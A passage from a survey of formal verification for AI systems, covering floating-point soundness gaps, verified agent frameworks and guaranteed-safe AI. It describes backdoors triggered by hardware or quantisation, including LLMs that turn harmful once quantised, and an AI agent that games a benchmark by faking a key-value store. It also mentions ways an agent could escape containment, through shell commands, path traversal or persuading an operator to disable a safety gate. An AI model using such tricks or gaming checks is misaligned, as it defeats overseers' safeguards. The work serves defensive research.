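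Interval bounds can meet the first standard and fail the second. Take a neuron that adds up 512 ones, then adds 2^53, then subtracts 2^53. A verifier that follows this order gets 512. No step needs rounding, so even an interval that allows for rounding error has both ends at 512. A GPU that happens to add 2^53 first loses each of the ones to rounding and gets 0. Giving the verifier more digits doesn't help, because 512 is already the exact sum.

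Szász and colleagues prove that the lower bound is safe if the verifier adds the numbers in the order that gives the lowest possible result. But if the environment can add them in any order, there are always sums for which a verifier using some other order misses a possible output. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably find the right order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Linear relaxation has the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants it reduces to interval arithmetic.

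They then built networks to exploit this. Starting with a classifier of handwritten digits, they added neurons whose sums come out differently in different environments, and connected them to a backdoor that makes the network get almost everything wrong. The trigger is the computer, so any picture will do. One network classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another reacted to the order of addition, and its accuracy depended on the software library, the processor and how many pictures it handled at once:

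| Library and processor | One picture at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks, including β-CROWN, a forerunner of the tool that now wins VNN-COMP. All ten configurations caught the backdoor in the table, because even simple interval bounds include its bad output. Only four caught a harder version, and none caught the version built on the 512 ones or a backdoor that activates at a precision other than the verifier's own.

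The 512-ones backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, but it still counts against the verifiers, since a proof should also hold in environments that were not tested. The precision result is more worrying in practice, because it only requires verifying a network in 64-bit arithmetic and running it in 32-bit.

All of these backdoors need an attacker who controls the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions, both with and without such an attacker. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates, but only for changes of size 0.00000004 to 0.000002, while the certificates people use cover changes of 0.14 to 0.3. At those larger sizes, a search found no false certificate for any ordinary test picture.

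Murray then altered one classifier by adding huge constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, but at least 24 of those certificates were now false. The same change to the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates. Rounding is probably a minor worry for a company that trains its own classifier, but a proof about real numbers offers little protection if the company downloads one from a stranger who designed the weights to exploit rounding.

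### From the training code to the server

Rounding is not the only difference, because the network usually changes form several times between training and use.

**Export.** Developers typically write a network in a framework such as PyTorch and convert it to an exchange format such as ONNX, which most verifiers read. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes how this step can change what the network computes. Some exporters run the network once on an example input and record the operations. If the company's code splits long emails into pieces but the example email was short, the exported network doesn't split any emails. Other common mistakes involve padding, or the masks that determine which words a model can use. The exported file may still run and give plausible answers, and a verifier can prove properties of it that the original network doesn't have.

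A compiler rewrites the network to run faster on particular hardware. It may merge several operations into one or choose another algorithm for the same layer. A correct rewrite doesn't change the output in exact arithmetic, but it changes the rounding in floating point. Some software also replaces numbers very close to zero with zero, which is why Murray avoided running the test networks in the framework TensorFlow.

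To save memory, developers often quantise a network, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so 0.37 might become 0.4. This rounding error is about six million times the error from storing 0.37 in single precision. The quantised network is a new function, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to it without a further argument. Good average performance after quantisation also doesn't show that every safeguard survived.

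Attackers can exploit quantisation. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced language models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised. The attack's success rates were 86% for making a model refuse harmless requests, 92% for making it insert advertisements, and 98% for making it comply with harmful requests. Someone who tests only the full-precision file would miss this behaviour. A developer can test quantised files too, but users often quantise a published model themselves, in ways the developer never tried.

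**Serving.** Language models usually pick each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so some variation in their answers is deliberate. But answers can also vary with greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which one prompt sent 1,000 times to a standard server program produced 80 different answers.

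In a post quoted by Willison, Thinking Machines conclude that answers to the same prompt vary mainly because the load on the server varies, and that this affects other kinds of processor as well as GPUs. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and GPU routines split up a sum differently depending on the size of the batch. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. The usual explanation had been that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines point out that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives results that are identical down to the last bit.

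Most of these differences are too small to change the next token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then repeated them under normal load. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, they soon had little in common, because the model continues from its own earlier text.

Hardware can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Both the accuracy and the length of the answers varied, most of all in BF16, a 16-bit number format. A clean test of the email agent therefore shows only what happened in one particular batch. The same email might get a different reply when the system is busier, and engineers who investigate a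 leak may be unable to reproduce it.

### Repairs and their costs

TorchLean addresses drift during export by using the same graph of operations to run the network, train it and prove things about it. George and colleagues built it in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. The developer writes the network once and can treat its numbers as exact reals for a theorem, intervals for bounds, or a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic for execution. Outside tools can search for proofs, but Lean checks what they find against the shared graph.

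TorchLean's model of 32-bit arithmetic is slow. One stage in the design of a controller took about 1,212 seconds in the model, some 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds or so it took in ordinary Python. TorchLean's built-in proof methods are also weaker than the best outside ones. On 30 questions about a digit classifier, they produced 6 proofs, while an outside solver produced 13. The proof also doesn't cover GPU routines, which must still be trusted. Developers can test whether a routine matches its definition, and TorchLean then lists the match as an assumption.

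Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the language for writing queries to verifiers, had no formal grammar, so tools came to accept incompatible variants. It also gave users no way to state what kind of numbers a network uses, so a user could ask about a 32-bit program and get an answer about real numbers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) requires every query to declare its number types. It also defines mathematically what each query means and formalises the standard in Agda, another proof-checking language.

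Most verifiers still reason about real numbers, so users may declare the type "real", which allows an answer that might not hold for the program. This seems a sensible compromise, because anyone who reads the query can see the caveat. However, the new standard relies on a separate definition of what the network file means, and ONNX has no formal definition. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

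Other researchers are trying to remove bugs from the verifiers themselves. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) covers VERAPAK, a verifier that cuts a region of inputs into smaller and smaller boxes and could miss a counterexample if it lost a box. The paper proves that the boxes always add up to the original region and that the cutting eventually stops. But the proof applies to a model of VERAPAK that uses real numbers, while the actual Python program uses floating point. The researchers could only test whether the two agree, so the verifier has the same kind of gap between proof and program as the networks it checks.

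Davis and colleagues report that another verifier, Marabou, already has a certified checker for its proofs. Neither approach closes the gap that Szász and colleagues identified, because a flawless verifier can still prove a theorem about something other than the running program.

Murray's own certifier does address that gap, for simple networks. The older check starts from the margin *m*, the winning class's lead over a rival, and a number *L* that limits how fast this lead can change as the input changes. It accepts an input if *m* > *L*·ε. Murray's check accepts it only if

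*m̂* > *L*·ε + *E*₁ + *E*₂,

where *m̂* is the lead that the program computed, *E*₁ limits the rounding error at the input itself, and *E*₂ limits it at every input within distance ε. These error limits hold whatever order the program adds in, although the machine-checked part of the proof covers just one order. The certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

The stricter check certified a smaller share of test inputs on all six models. On five of them, the share fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, a classifier of small colour photographs, it fell from 46% to 19%, and extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 33%. In 16-bit arithmetic the check certified nothing, which is a serious limit because language models often run at 16 bits or fewer. The theory also doesn't cover merged operations or specialised GPU routines, and the certifier is itself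 an unverified Python program.

A more direct approach would be to verify the program code, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

With fixed-point arithmetic, a verifier would not need to account for the order of additions. The program stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit, as a bank counts in cents, so sums are exact in any order as long as they fit in the available space. Szász and colleagues point to this as a route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard had already suggested quantised networks for the same reason. The developer has to convert the network first and verify the converted version. Many quantised language models would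 still have the problem, because they store their weights in a few bits but do the sums in floating point.

The available fix for language models is deterministic inference, which makes a server return the same answer to the same prompt every time. Thinking Machines wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with these, all 1,000 runs of their prompt gave the same answer. Gond and colleagues found that such routines made matrix multiplication up to 63% slower. They also measured a server handling 11 requests at once, which normally produced 931 tokens per second but only 415 if one of the requests needed a reproducible answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines.

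LLM-42 generates text at full speed and then recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size. If the two versions disagree, it goes back to the last token that matched. More than half of requests never need to go back. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast routines and controls the shape of the batches, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than fixed-order routines. In *TAO* (2025), someone checking a provider's computation accepts any result within set limits on rounding error for each operation, so the computation doesn't have to be deterministic.

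Determinism also makes verification easier. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes practically sound if the verifier follows the server's exact order, precision and rounding rules. A backdoor like the one in the table could still exist on a deterministic server, but it would fire either every time or never, and a company that tests on that server would find out which.

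## Deciding what to prove: specifications and models of the world

Even a proof that accounts for the server's exact arithmetic covers only the program's output, and harm happens afterwards. The company's agent produces a text and an address. Whether sending that text harms a customer depends on who reads mail at the address, which nobody can learn by analysing the program. A more serious case is a machine that makes DNA to order from a string of letters. Whether its product is dangerous depends on what the molecule does inside a body. Checking that a system "does no harm" therefore requires a description of how its outputs affect the world and a rule about which effects count as harm.

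Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around these two things and a way to check them. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. It has to handle uncertainty that engineers can express as probabilities (Bayesian) and uncertainty that they can't put a number on (Knightian).
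- A safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Other people can audit the certificate.

One way to write the goal is to let 𝓜 be the set of all world models that the engineers can't rule out. For an AI system π, the verifier has to show that

P(harm | π, *M*) ≤ ε for every *M* in 𝓜.

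The probabilities inside each model express the first kind of uncertainty, and the set 𝓜 expresses the second.

### A small example

Suppose an AI controls the pump of a water tank 10 metres deep. In the world model, the water level *x* changes each minute by *a* + *w* metres. The AI sets *a* anywhere from −1 (drain at full power) to 1 (fill at full power). Rain, leaks and consumption make up *w*, which can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The specification is that the tank never overflows or runs dry.

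The AI's choice first passes through a simple gate. Above 8 metres the gate drains at full power whatever the AI chose, and below 2 metres it fills at full power. The certificate is the claim that a level between 0.5 and 9.5 metres will stay in that range forever. An auditor only has to check one step from each starting point:

- From 2 to 8 metres, the AI's choice goes through. The level changes by at most 1.5 metres, so it ends between 0.5 and 9.5.
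- Above 8 metres, the level falls by 0.5 to 1.5 metres, so it ends between 6.5 and 9.
- Below 2 metres, it rises by 0.5 to 1.5 metres, so it ends between 1 and 3.5.

Finding a range that works may take a long search in a bigger system, but checking one is much easier. A regulator can therefore let an AI do the search without trusting the AI or its developer.

Real rain has no hard limit, so a realistic guarantee would include a probability. If a storm heavier than the model allows comes on one day in a million, and days are independent, the chance of at least one such storm in ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3650, or about 0.4%. The arithmetic is certain, but the one-in-a-million figure is an estimate from weather records.

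Dalrymple and colleagues allow components to be imperfect. They rank world models on a scale that starts with no explicit model, followed by learned simulators that nobody can inspect. Higher up are models that human experts have audited, and near the top are models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. If a verifier can't produce a full proof, a bound on the probability of harm may be enough. They also want monitoring while the system runs. If the tank's level jumps by two metres in a minute, the world model is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. The system should then switch to a backup, which only helps if the monitor detects the error in time.

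The specification involves choices too. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. The tank's controller would then not be at fault for a flood that would have happened anyway. But somebody has to decide whether "doing nothing" means leaving the pump off or leaving it to the person who ran it before.

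### The claim that only proof will do

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. It argues that the only way to guarantee control over AGI is to build it so that it provably satisfies human requirements, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Under this proposal, chips would run only programs certified as safe, and DNA machines and drones would operate only with a proof of safety. Even an AI that nobody understands could be required to supply a proof for each action it recommends.

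If a guarantee means a proof, then only proof can provide one, almost by definition, but the proof covers only the worlds that the model allows. The certificate for the tank rules out an overflow in all of those worlds. A burst dam upstream that the model leaves out would still flood the tank, and the proof would still be valid. Tegmark's argument therefore also depends on the same paper's claim that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems.

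### Can anyone build the models?

A single number describes the state of the world for the tank, but a model for the DNA machine would have to predict what an unfamiliar virus does to a human body over months or years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a stripped-down cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. It is even less clear what to model for a chatbot that must never mislead anyone. A true answer can mislead if someone posts it out of context, so the model would have to include the people who might read it and what they already believe.

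Similar trouble arises even when everything involved is software. An engineer can prove that a program has no exploitable memory errors, because the proof requires only the program and the rules of its language. Proving that the program never harms another computer is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in somebody else's database server, and the engineer doesn't have a model of every server on the internet.

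A good model also needs data about the starting state. Google's researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up more than a million petabytes and describe only one person. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from data and making conservative allowances for what remains unknown.

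Another problem is establishing that a proof applies to a particular physical machine. A buyer who receives a DNA machine and a valid certificate still has to check that the machine is the one the certificate describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann lists this problem among the programme's open ones and suggests that methods from cryptography and supply-chain security could help but would need adapting.

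Supporters of provable safety have replied that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that every branch of engineering has well-tested models of its own. That is a fair answer to the objection that the laws are missing, but nobody can calculate the course of an infection from particle physics. Engineers usually get their higher-level models from measurements, which support an estimate but not a proof.

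A better reply is that a safety model can be imprecise, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. It may also allow for things that won't happen. The tank's model permits half a metre of rain every minute, which is unrealistic but harmless. Supporters add that engineers can design systems to be easy to model, as the gate was. The drawback is that a cautious model may make every useful action look dangerous. If all an engineer knows about new DNA sequences is that some are deadly, the only provably safe machine is one that makes none of them.

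AI has made finding proofs much cheaper, but it doesn't remove these objections, because they concern what goes into the theorem.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) names the two weaknesses that Russell and colleagues found in verification theorems. The requirement gap (a wrong ψ) is the difference between what people want and the requirements they wrote down. The model gap (a false φ) is the difference between the real world and the model they used for checking.

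In their main example, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Its version handled about six times as much traffic and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The benchmark generated all its values from one starting number, so the program saved that number and recalculated each value when asked.

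The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users give it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of it either. The model gap was that the benchmark used predictable values, while real users store arbitrary ones. Closing either gap would have left the other open, although a more realistic benchmark would have exposed this program.

A proof closes a third gap, the evaluation gap, in which a program violates the written requirements and the tests miss it. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a proof checker will be much harder for AI systems to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The argument holds for the evaluation gap, but if the model of the environment had allowed only predictable values, the fake store could still have come with a valid proof.

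People have made such mistakes for as long as they have written software. An AI agent makes them more dangerous because it tries many more versions and may lack the common sense that would lead a human engineer to reject a store that stores nothing. Similarly, in guaranteed safe AI, a system that searches for plans that are provably safe in the model may find plans that are safe in the model but not in the real world.

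Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed. People often discover what they want only after seeing what they got. For example, a company may not realise that large refunds need human approval until its agent pays out the first one. Adding detail to a model of the world doesn't settle what the model still leaves out.

Their exception is a fully bounded task, such as adding two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and the requirement that the output be (*x* + *y*) mod 256 fully specifies what anyone wants from the sum. Both gaps can be closed for that property, but they can reopen if the buyer also cares about speed or heat.

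### Which targets survive

Software with a mathematical purpose comes closest to the adder. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a version of the compression library zlib with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns exactly the original data. If *C* compresses and *D* decompresses, the specification is *D*(*C*(*x*)) = *x* for every file *x*. This specification needs no model of people or cells. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it, so a small requirement gap remains.

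Physical systems with a few measurable quantities, such as the tank, are a reasonable second choice. The guarantee is conditional, but the conditions are short enough for an expert to read, and a monitor can check them.

Engineers can't prove that the DNA machine is harmless, but they could prove that it never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. This proof needs no biology. It doesn't cover new viruses, though, so the easier specification moves the difficulty from the model gap to the requirement gap. The machine would still be worth having, as long as nobody calls it provably safe. Proving that a chatbot never misleads anyone isn't a realistic goal, since nobody can write either the model or the specification.

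The British programme, Safeguarded AI, has also moved towards the easier targets, though for other reasons. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, backed it with £59 million, and work began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. It was meant to build tools for modelling and proof, train specialised AI to use them, and demonstrate the results on physical systems. By April 2025 nine UK teams had funding for the demonstrations, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Ammann recalls that the programme also had a political aim, to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that check its guarantees.

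In November 2025 Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped the specialised AI strand because general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that strand to the tools. It later cancelled the second round of physical demonstrations and turned to cybersecurity, while the first-round projects continued. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

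ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that "pure cyber" attacks are a bounded problem because they consist of sending bits to a computer, and engineers can in principle describe every route by which bits can enter. The definition excludes deceiving staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as working out a secret key from a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of the damage. The call also concedes that specifications can be incomplete, threat models can omit real attacks, and the trusted base can fail. The plan therefore includes an independent team that tries to break each system in the seventh week of every eight-week cycle.

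So far the programme has mostly produced groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams whose task was to define common languages for world models, specifications and certificates, and several of these teams have finished. Two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability certificates for the parts of a system. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, but gives no results yet. The call set September 1, 2026 as the first start date and November 2027 as the end date.

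### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that the whole effort is impossible in principle. They often cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. No single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever do harm. Suppose one could. Take any harmless program *Q* and write a new program that runs *Q* and then, if *Q* finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when *Q* finishes, so the checker could tell whether any harmless program will finish. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, and it is still impossible if the programs are limited to harmless ones.

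The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence uses the same construction. A containment program would have to predict whether the AI will harm people, and stop it if so. But a superintelligence could run any program, including "run *Q*, then do harm", so no containment program can always predict correctly.

This rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but not one that sometimes returns "don't know". A cautious operator can refuse to run anything that lacks a valid proof, and checking a finished proof is a routine task that always ends. The operator will reject some safe programs, including some that run a *Q* that never finishes. That is inconvenient, but engineers can write a program whose safety is easy to prove, so they don't need to verify every possible program.

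Undecidability also requires unlimited memory. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible memory states, so in principle one could find out whether a program halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state. That number has 2,467 digits, so in practice this could take far too long. Verifying a single pass through a neural network is also decidable, but can be extremely slow.

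The water tank shows another way around the theorem. The AI that controls the pump could be any program, because the proof relies only on the gate. If the AI never answers, the gate can treat its silence as *a* = 0. As long as the world model holds, we can know that the tank won't overflow without predicting what the AI will do. However, the model assumes that the AI can affect the tank only through the pump. If the AI can also email the operator and persuade her to switch off the gate, the proof no longer applies.

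Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims more broadly that even if somebody built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. The paper quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that "provably safe" AGI is feasible. Goertzel notes that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes, and suspects that any provable design would need far too much computing power. These concerns about the model gap and computing power are serious, but they don't prove impossibility. The paper also quotes an intuition that nobody will be able to prove anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems. The gate is a limited counterexample, since the AI behind it can be arbitrarily complex. The intuition may well be right for properties that depend on the AI's own judgement, such as whether its advice is honest.

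Yampolskiy's original challenge, to build a system that keeps proving its own safety as it redesigns itself, faces a more specific obstacle. A result of the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that requires such a proof before approving a successor with the same proof system will therefore never approve one. People can avoid this by keeping the proof checker outside the AI and requiring each new version to supply a proof of the same fixed property. They then have to trust the checker on other grounds, which makes it part of the trusted base.

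## Verifying the software around the model

The gate on the water tank keeps the level in range whatever the AI outputs, so nobody has to prove anything about the AI. Engineers can similarly assume that a language model might output anything, and prove that the software around it permits only allowed actions. An agent framework is a conventional program, and people have been proving properties of conventional programs for decades.

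### Safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that most of the effort should go into the software around the model. They distinguish "safe AI", where the model itself is trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", where the system stays safe even if the model isn't. They reason that confidence in a component comes from knowing how it works and how it fails. Engineers know this about traditional software but not about neural networks, so they should treat the network as an untrusted black box and check its outputs from outside while the system runs. Training and prompting can reduce a language model's errors, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect huge numbers of individually rare defects to remain.

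The argument works best for systems like self-driving cars, which have plenty of traditional engineering around the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that for a general-purpose assistant, it is hard even to specify a correct answer, and the checker will probably need to use AI itself. They want the checker to differ in design from the model and to be demonstrably more reliable. They also call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem", which seems too strong because an AI checker would also need aligning.

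Control engineers have long paired a safety monitor with a backup controller. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, well-understood controller as backup. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

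The gate has to take over early enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow. The level in the 10-metre tank can rise by 1.5 metres between checks, so the gate has to take over at 8.5 metres or lower. If it took over only at 9 metres, the tank could overflow between checks even with a sound fallback.

The pattern also needs a safe fallback. For the email agent, the fallback could be to hold the message until a person has looked at it, which has little downside. But nobody can recall a sent email, so the guard has to check each message before the agent sends it.

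### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, turn this idea into a theorem about agent frameworks. Suppose an agent can do three things, and the policy is that it may write only under the folder /work:

- ReadFile(*path*)
- WriteFile(*path*, *data*)
- HttpGet(*url*), which fetches a web page

These are typed actions. A small piece of code converts the model's text into one of these three forms, and the framework accepts nothing else.

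The proof treats the model as an unconstrained oracle. Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can declare a Dafny method that returns an action and leave out its body, and the verifier must then allow for every possible action. The proof therefore holds whether the model is helpful, has been manipulated by a prompt injection or is trying to break out.

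For each action, the framework produces a boundary event, which represents what it does to the outside world:

- ReadFile(*p*) produces Read(*p*).
- For WriteFile(*p*, *d*), the framework works out which file *p* really refers to. If that file, *q*, is under /work, it produces Wrote(*q*, *d*). Otherwise it produces Refused and writes nothing.
- HttpGet(*u*) produces Fetched(*u*).

The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on the state before the step, the action, the event and the state afterwards. Here it requires that if *e* is Wrote(*q*, *d*), then *q* is under /work. A policy can also depend on the state. For example, "no Deleted event unless the state records the owner's approval" would have protected Summer Yue's inbox even after the agent lost her instruction.

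The policy holds in this example because only WriteFile can produce a Wrote event, and only after the check has succeeded. Real frameworks also have retries, logs and error handling, so Moon and Varshney split the work. They prove the policy for a simple abstract machine *M*, then prove that the implementation *I* refines *M*. This requires a relation that says which states of the two machines match, another that says which events match, and three conditions:

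- **R1.** *M* and *I* start in matching states.
- **R2.** Whenever their states match and *I* takes a step on action *a*, *M* can take a step on the same action that produces a matching event and ends in a matching state.
- **R3.** For every such pair of steps, if *M*'s step satisfies *M*'s policy, then *I*'s step satisfies *I*'s policy.

Suppose the implementation has a retry routine that skips the path check. On WriteFile("/etc/passwd", …), *I* could then write the file, while *M* can only refuse, so R2 fails. If an engineer tried to fix the proof by declaring that this write "matches" a refusal, R3 would fail, because the refusal satisfies the policy and the write doesn't.

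The soundness theorem states that if *M* satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, and *I* refines *M*, then every step of *I* satisfies *I*'s policy, whatever chooses the actions. The proof starts with any run of *I*. R1 gives *M* a matching start, and R2 builds a run of *M* with the same actions, one step at a time. Every step of that run is safe by assumption, and R3 carries the safety of each step back to *I*. The proof uses no facts about the AI model, so a more capable model doesn't weaken the theorem.

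Such a result does not rule out leaks if the policy restricts only writing. The agent in the example could read the customer list and then fetch a web address with the list written into it, and both actions would comply with the policy. A company worried about leaks also needs a policy on HttpGet, such as a list of approved sites.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. Their version has four kinds of action and a three-part policy: the agent reads files only inside a workspace folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps. A pipeline of Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and compiled the verified code to Python.

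The final lemma requires every recorded file path to start with the workspace folder. If the check only compares text, the path /work/../customers.csv passes, even though ".." leads back out of the folder. To prevent this, the system has to resolve the path before checking it, as the framework in the example does.

A subtler failure occurred with one of the two test agents, which looked up documents from an approved list. The pipeline's template for safety properties had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the AI filling in the template could see the agent's code, it identified the mismatch and left the tool-call field empty. The property "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true only because there were no tool calls to check, and the approved list of documents went unchecked. The specification still passed all three of the pipeline's quality checks. When the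 AI couldn't see the code, it put the documents in the tool-call field, so the property was not empty. Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline needs another check for properties that are true only because they are empty.

### Adding a shell command

Many agents can also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Suppose the company adds RunShell(*command*), and the framework produces the event Ran(*command*). The old proof still holds, because every Wrote event still concerns a file under /work. But the command "echo hello > /etc/motd" changes a file outside /work without producing a Wrote event.

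The theorem about events remains true, but the assumption that connects events to the world fails. This assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, is that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed actions and appears as a boundary event.

The framework can't guarantee which files a command will write by inspecting it before running it, because a command can start any program, and by Rice's theorem no checker can always tell which files an arbitrary program will write. A cautious checker could allow only a few commands whose effects it can fully determine, such as copying a file within /work, but then the company has replaced the shell with a few narrower actions. In Moon and Varshney's words, a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". If the company keeps the shell, it has to run it inside a sandbox, and the guarantee then depends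 on the sandbox working correctly.

Even without a shell, an agent can cause effects beyond its permissions. If a nightly job runs every script in /work, an agent that can write only to that directory can do anything the job can do.

Moon and Varshney list further limits. Their model leaves out concurrency, so another process might replace a file in /work with a link to somewhere else between the check and the write. It also leaves out side channels, such as information hidden in the timing of permitted requests. The theorem does not cover the code that turns the language model's text into typed actions, or bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware.

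The proofs also don't cover the content of what the model says. A proof can show that the email agent writes only to approved addresses, but not that its messages are true or that they don't reveal one customer's information to another. (CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, can catch some of these leaks.) Verifying the software around the model is therefore most useful when the worst outcomes are actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting a database or paying a stranger.

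### How verified software has held up

Engineers have more experience with verified conventional software than with verified agent frameworks. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) names two landmarks: seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), and CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into machine code.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the main proof of the seL4 kernel in 2009. It shows that about 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware are correct. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced a proof for 64-bit Arm processors that an application can't learn information from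 the kernel without authorisation. This proof also depends on a published list of assumptions.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program prescribes. Its creator, Xavier Leroy, reported in 2009 that the work had taken about 42,000 lines and three person-years. Two years later, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with randomly generated programs. They found bugs in every compiler, but CompCert's were in parts the proof didn't cover. In about six CPU-years of searching, they found no case where the verified part produced wrong code.

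*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern. It identified 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The other five were in the specifications and the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols. The bugs still had serious consequences, including crashed servers and wrong results. One shim bug let a client insert extra commands into a request, and one tool could report a file as verified after the prover had crashed.

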